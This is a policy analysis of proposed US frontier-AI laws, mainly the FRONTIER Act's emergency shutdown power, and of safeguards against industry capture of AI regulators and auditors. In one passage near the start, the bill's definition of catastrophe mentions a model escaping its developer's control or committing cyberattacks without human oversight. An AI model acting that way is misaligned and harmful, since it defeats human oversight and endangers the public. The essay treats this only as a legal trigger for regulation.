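Under the Great American AI Act, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could restrict a developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft also lists fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the head of a safety group who thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's leaked bill would also require officials to prove the danger in court before acting, whereas the FRONTIER Act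 lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute materially to it in one of three ways: helping someone make a weapon, including a cyberweapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. If the secretary preliminarily decides that this risk is imminent, the following deadlines would apply.

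| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to rule, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding |

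These rules would have improved on what happened to Fable. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the order, and lift it once Anthropic met them. If he had decided there was no time to warn the company, he would have had to explain why in writing. At a hearing, he would have had to produce the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. After a provisional order lapsed, he could not have issued another like it without materially different facts.

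The protection in court is much weaker. No judge could review the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The shutdown of Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without any court examining the evidence. The developer could still sue in the meantime to argue that the power is unconstitutional. But that exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish criticism, which was the main claim in Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon. The hearing only partly substitutes for court review, because the secretary decides its outcome and can choose the hearing officer. A court reviewing a final order could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

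Section 8, which contains the emergency power, has other gaps. The secretary need not check whether a competitor's model is equally dangerous, so a developer has little protection against being singled out. He must apply published testing methods before making a final finding, but only if he has published any. The section entitles the developer to everything the secretary relied on, but it has no procedure for showing the developer secret evidence, even though it lets officials send Congress a classified annex. It also allows orders that cover only some customers, so a secretary could use an emergency order to create another list of approved users.

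Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would advise the secretary, who could overrule the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this office and lets the secretary appoint its head. An official who owes the job to the secretary may hesitate to object to an order the secretary wants.

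Other critics think the emergency power is too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that developers would have to report incidents that hurt nobody, while the government could act only on very large dangers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far but criticises its definition of a frontier model. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

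One clause is meant to stop officials from bypassing the Act. It makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court. This would be the strongest safeguard in the bill, but it depends on the reason officials give. The Fable letter cited export controls for emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same grounds, avoid the words "catastrophic risk" and argue that the clause doesn't apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to any order that stops a model for safety or security reasons.

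The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The details above come from the July text, so they may change. The Senate negotiators had not published text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

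A competing House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to a different department, Homeland Security. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could face two departments with overlapping powers, and officials could choose whichever law restrained them less.

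### Acting fast and reviewing soon

The main objection to these safeguards is that attackers can act while officials hold hearings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must always keep the authority to act, even if private auditors eventually do most of the checking. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause $50 million of damage each day it stayed on sale, and that withdrawing a harmless one would cost its developer and customers $10 million a day. If officials think the model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, withdrawing it prevents $15 million of expected damage a day, which is more than the $10 million it costs. They should therefore withdraw it immediately, even though it is probably harmless.

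A week later, tests might reduce the chance to 10 per cent. Withdrawal would then prevent $5 million of expected damage a day but still cost $10 million a day. Keeping the order for the remaining 38 days of a 45-day limit would do $190 million more harm than good. Officials who have publicly raised an alarm may be slow to admit this, and those who want something from the company have a reason not to admit it. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an emergency is a much weaker reason for delaying a review than for issuing an order quickly.

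American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Congress could likewise let the secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge to examine the evidence within a week or two. The judge might defer too much to the government, but officials would have to make their case to someone outside their department.

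Opponents of formal powers worry that granting them will lead officials to intervene more often. When Trump cancelled the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the alternative was private access deals, which Dean Ball has called "opaque and essentially lawless". They added that large companies may hesitate to use the latest models if unsure whether doing so exposes them to significant risks. Events in the following months supported their complaint about informal requests but didn't show that a formal process replaces them. Ten days after the order created a voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research also came long after officials had finished the framework. But the framework was voluntary and secret and gave no right of appeal, so it was hardly a fair test of what a public statute could do.

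Even a good statute is hard to apply to requests that officials never put in writing. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a police officer would visit the distributor afterwards, and the distributor would withdraw the titles. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful censorship. The publishers who sued had the notices as evidence. A developer that gets a telephone call from an official has no such document and, after what happened to Anthropic, little desire to sue.

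A public log of requests to delay or limit a model would help, with technical details removed and publication postponed where necessary. The Great American AI Act included a more modest step, a study that would examine how the government pressures AI companies over content and recommend how people could obtain redress. The commerce secretary would have carried out the study, and the secretary's department had issued the Fable order by the time the FRONTIER Act appeared. The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves the study out.

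## Safeguards against industry influence

Published criteria, deadlines and appeals restrain officials, but they do little about a company that has won them over. Legislators also can't simply keep companies and officials apart. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021), a book about banks' influence on their regulators, considers some influence inevitable because officials need the industry's knowledge to write sensible rules. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that close ties can even serve the public, for example when a company helps officials avoid a rule's unintended harm. A good safeguard therefore lets companies inform officials but makes it harder for companies to mislead or reward them.

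### Experts who work for the government

Government engineers can test an AI model instead of relying on the developer's description of it. They can also repeat a company's tests, check its cost estimates and draft a compliance threshold without asking a lobbyist for the wording. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that American state legislators with little staff and experience relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group through which companies and conservative legislators draft laws together. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that officials borrow more from industry when they can't do the work themselves.

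The main obstacle is pay. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. At Thomas's figure, a team of 50 would cost $50 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion. A developer that size could afford to fund the team, but Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn so much.

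Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects Congress to underfund a government regulator even if both parties support it. His example is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which had bipartisan backing but too little money and outdated computer systems. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people willing to put up with such obstacles to serve the public.

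Expert staff can still favour the industry, because many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. In a May 2026 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked that officials also consult academics and independent research organisations, so that they would not depend on developers for all their outside expertise.

### Who pays the regulator and the auditor

A regulator that depends on yearly votes in Congress can lose its budget if companies lobby against it. Charging those companies fees avoids this problem, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* recommends fees as a steadier way to pay for evaluators and testing equipment. But fees can make a regulator lenient if the companies can take their money elsewhere. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the income of its regulator,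 the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation later found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank year after year without making it fix them. Congress abolished the office after the crisis.

Under Illinois's law on frontier AI, every large developer must pay a share of what the law costs to administer, and developers can't choose another agency. Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would then supply much of the money, and Congress would set a minimum and a maximum so that nobody could underfund the regulator. Companies could still lobby over the rate. American drug companies, for instance, negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration every five years over the fees they pay and the review targets attached to them.

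Auditors have a similar conflict of interest when the company they judge also pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measures how much a different arrangement could help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

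The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements.
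4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new system, the rate was 80 per cent lower, at about 6 per cent. The same auditors reported more honestly at factories in the new system than at factories still in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

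Gujarat's existing rules had not stopped the cheating, even though they looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. The experiment tested all four changes together, so its results don't show which mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they may not apply to other industries. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution readings. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer followed its own safety plan.

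Even so, the experiment is a good reason to worry about the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed forbids financial interests between the developer and the auditor, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law includes none of the four changes tested in Gujarat.

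A ban on paying auditors for a good result doesn't remove their incentive to report one. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 10 to 50 per cent. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor an expected $2 million, even though no payment depended on the result. Illinois officials may also struggle to notice a lenient audit, because the developer removes confidential material before sending them the report. DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to see the full version.

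### Publishing meetings and drafts

If officials publish whom they meet and what was discussed, people who disagree can reply before the decision. For many decisions at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, a company that argues its case to an official in private must generally file a public summary within two business days. A White House office that reviews draft regulations has also kept a public record of its meetings with outsiders since 1993. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation, used this record to count the people who had attended over ten years. Disclosure evidently hadn't balanced attendance, since about 65 per cent represented industry, roughly five times as many as represented public-interest groups.

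Published drafts can show which words changed after a company objected. Critics could compare successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and see it grow weaker. By contrast, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to the White House's framework for reviewing new models, and the public has seen neither the edits nor the framework.

The main weakness is that people can use a channel the rule doesn't cover. A rule about lobbyists' meetings with agencies would probably not have covered David Sacks's phone call to the president in May. Companies can also let a trade association speak for them, and officials can describe a meeting only as "a discussion of AI policy". Officials would also have to delay publishing reports of unfixed security flaws.

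Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between government and industry, modeled partly on tobacco control. Under guidelines adopted in 2008 for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and openly. AI regulators could be just as open about their meetings, but they could not keep contact to the same minimum. A health ministry can regulate cigarettes without the manufacturers' help, whereas an AI agency needs developers to let it test their unreleased models.

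Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed a public catalogue of the government's testing methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. This would make it harder for a company to mislead officials with selective test results, because outside experts could compare its claims with the government's findings.

### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

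American law generally forbids officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Senior officials must also wait at least a year after leaving before lobbying their old agency. These rules make it harder to reward an official, and they reduce the value of a former official's contacts.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for access to the senator. In a 2018 study of the US patent office, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them.

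But the hope of a private job can make officials stricter. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. A long ban on such jobs might therefore weaken enforcement and deter good recruits. An AI engineer who would have to give up most of a $1 million salary to work for the government may refuse if she also couldn't return to the industry for several years after leaving.

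A narrower ban could stop a former official from contacting her old agency or working on a model she had reviewed, while still letting her do other technical work for a developer. But it would not stop her from advising a colleague on whom to call at the agency. Rules on investments also have exceptions. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some technology investments.

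Officials can also be biased against a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that reviewers step aside if their part of government is suing a developer or in a contract dispute with it. Under such a rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Anthropic's models during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. But the rule could remove the most qualified reviewers, and a company might sue to get rid of them.

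### Giving public-interest groups a seat

In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a safeguard that relies less on officials' honesty. They observed that the conditions that help officials and companies cooperate also help companies capture officials. For example, an inspector who has dealt with the same factory for ten years may settle problems quickly because she trusts the manager, or overlook them for the same reason. Rotating inspectors would prevent some capture but also destroy useful trust.

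Ayres and Braithwaite propose including a public-interest group in the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in their negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Workplace safety law in the Australian state of Victoria has some of these features. Workers can elect representatives who inspect the workplace and issue provisional notices ordering the employer to fix a hazard.

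In AI, a group representing hospital patients could see the lists of proposed trusted partners and object if officials left out the main suppliers of hospital software. It could also read a developer's full safety audit and sue if the regulator ignored a serious failure.

A company would then have to win over the group as well as the official. Suppose a developer would save $10 million if nobody acted on a failed test, and could win the official's silence with a future job worth $1 million. If it could also silence the group with a $1 million donation, it would spend $2 million to save $10 million. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to let other groups compete for the role. If any of 20 groups could discover the failure and replace a group that stayed silent, the developer might have to pay all of them. Including the official's job, the total would be $21 million, which is more than it could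 save.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A group may depend on donors who own shares in a developer, or may exaggerate a danger to raise money. It can also share a company's aims without receiving anything from it. For example, Google and the campaign group Encode AI both supported the Senate's proposed antitrust exemption, but that doesn't show that Google had captured Encode AI. Competition among groups helps only if they have different funders and aims, since 20 groups with the same main donor could all stay silent.

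Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in factory safety, because each extra group with access raises the risk of leaks. A workable version might clear staff at one or two groups for full access, give the others a summary, and choose new groups every few years.

California considered creating a commission to set standards for AI audits, with one seat for someone representing workers' interests and another open to consumer advocates, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no such commission. Instead, it directs a state agency to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to include consumers or workers in them.

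### A public agency or private evaluators

Governments can test AI models and enforce safety rules through a public agency, or they can leave much of the work to private organisations under public supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They think the government has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

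An agency with such broad responsibilities may be harder for frontier developers to capture, because it would also hear from advertisers, app makers and cloud customers with different interests. But the largest technology companies operate in several of these markets and could lobby the agency about all of them. Ball, who wrote his framework as a think-tank researcher before joining OpenAI, also worries about industries that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors and media companies could press a central regulator to slow AI down or to require a licensed professional to check its work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

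The president could also capture the agency for political ends. Thomas points out that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence would protect a new agency much less than it once would have.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private organisations to set standards and inspect developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join one. If a developer joined, people harmed by someone's misuse of its model generally could not sue it, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects the organisations to compete on cost and to find better ways of checking models, often by using AI themselves.

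Developers may seek certification from the most lenient organisation. Something similar happened with public regulators in 2007, when the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent organisation's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax organisation, which might lose its licence because of another developer's model.

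The threat of revoking an organisation's licence becomes less believable as the organisation grows. If one organisation certified five of the six frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits. Officials might hesitate to do that over one developer's failure, and the developers would know it. Legislators could cap each organisation's market share or let the commission remove protection from individual developers.

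Ball recognises that these organisations would need to hire people from the industry. He suggests making staff sell their investments in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from the boards and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. These rules address inspectors' past employment and investments, but not the income the organisations earn from developers that are free to leave.

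An early version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private organisation had certified its model. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case, so a developer gains less from a lenient audit. Developers may still pay the organisation that assesses them, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation must also report every year on changes in its funding.

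A single private standard-setter would stop developers from choosing among competing standard-setters but would give its largest members more power over the rules. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that industry would fund it and that most of its board members would be independent.

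Thomas proposes a board for AI with a balance similar to FINRA's, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would automatically have a seat. New independent members would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent ones. This would keep out people the industry considers incompetent, but it would also let developers reject a candidate for being too critical. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule and could write its own if the body failed to act.

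Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also quote the campaign group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. The Cato Institute recounts how gaps in the securities industry's self-regulation led Congress to expand the commission's powers in 1975, which suggests that self-regulation eventually needs a strong public agency.

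Who selects, pays and checks an evaluator matters more than whether it is public or private. In Gujarat, the same private auditors reported much more honestly under a system that gave the factories they audited no say in those decisions. An AI agency could likewise assign private evaluators at random, pay them from a levy and repeat some of their tests. It would need fewer government engineers than if it tested every model itself, but still enough to recognise a bad evaluation. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, assignments would be more predictable than in Gujarat, and each evaluator would repeatedly work with the same few developers.

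### Spreading the benefits of access

Governments can also make influence less profitable by giving more people the benefits of restricted models. If independent researchers can test a model before its general release, officials depend less on the developer's results. But a developer that decides who gets access can exclude its critics. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data.

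Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national officials decide which researchers may obtain data from the largest online platforms. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds their work. A similar rule for AI could let approved researchers test a model through the developer's service without receiving its weights. But officials would then control another list of approved people, which would need published criteria as much as the list of trusted partners does.

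Researchers also need computing power to check results or study open-weight models. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies supply some of these resources. California also began planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, under SB 53. Such programmes reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies only if the government pays for most of the computing, since a researcher may hesitate to criticise a donor. They won't produce many competitors to the leading developers, because frontier training is so expensive.

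Small hospitals, banks and utilities need staff as much as access. Suppose 50 rural hospitals use the same patient-record software, which has 40 serious flaws, and each hospital has one technician who can investigate one flaw a day. If every technician got the new model, all 50 would spend 40 days investigating the same flaws. A shared team of ten could investigate them in four days and send the results to the software's maker, whose update would protect every hospital. The hospitals would still need help installing the update without interrupting care.

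After Congress began paying American doctors to adopt electronic health records in 2009, the government funded 62 regional centres to help small practices install them. Similar centres could repair software for hospitals, community banks and water companies that can't afford a security team. They would also weaken the case for giving early access only to large companies, since one centre could use a restricted model on behalf of hundreds of small organisations.

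Companies sometimes offer such help themselves, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it offered small rural hospitals discounts of up to 75 per cent on its security products. A hospital that accepts may be much safer, but it may also find it hard to change supplier when the discount ends. A public programme can reduce that risk by letting hospitals choose among several suppliers and paying for repairs whichever product they use.

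Each safeguard leaves companies at least one other way to exert influence:

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts | Misleading officials about what a model can do | Hiring the experts; persuading their superiors |
| Compulsory fees | Threatening the regulator's budget | Lobbying over the rate |
| Auditors assigned at random and paid centrally | Choosing or dropping an auditor because of its findings | Withholding information; influencing the audit standard |
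| Published meetings and drafts | Secret lobbying and unexplained changes of wording | Personal calls; trade associations; open campaigns |
| Conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods | Rewarding officials with investments or jobs | Waivers; behind-the-scenes advice; campaign donations |
| A seat for public-interest groups | Private deals between a company and its regulator | Funding the groups or sharing their aims |
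| A broad public agency | Writing the industry's own rules; choosing a lenient regulator | Lobbying the agency, Congress or the president |
| Competing private evaluators | Capturing one central regulator | Choosing the most lenient evaluator |
| Independent researchers' access | Control over the evidence about a model | Funding friendly research |
| Public computing | Making researchers depend on companies for computing power | Donating the computing; lobbying over who receives it |
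| Shared help for small organisations | Using connections to monopolise early protection | Discounts that tie customers to one supplier |
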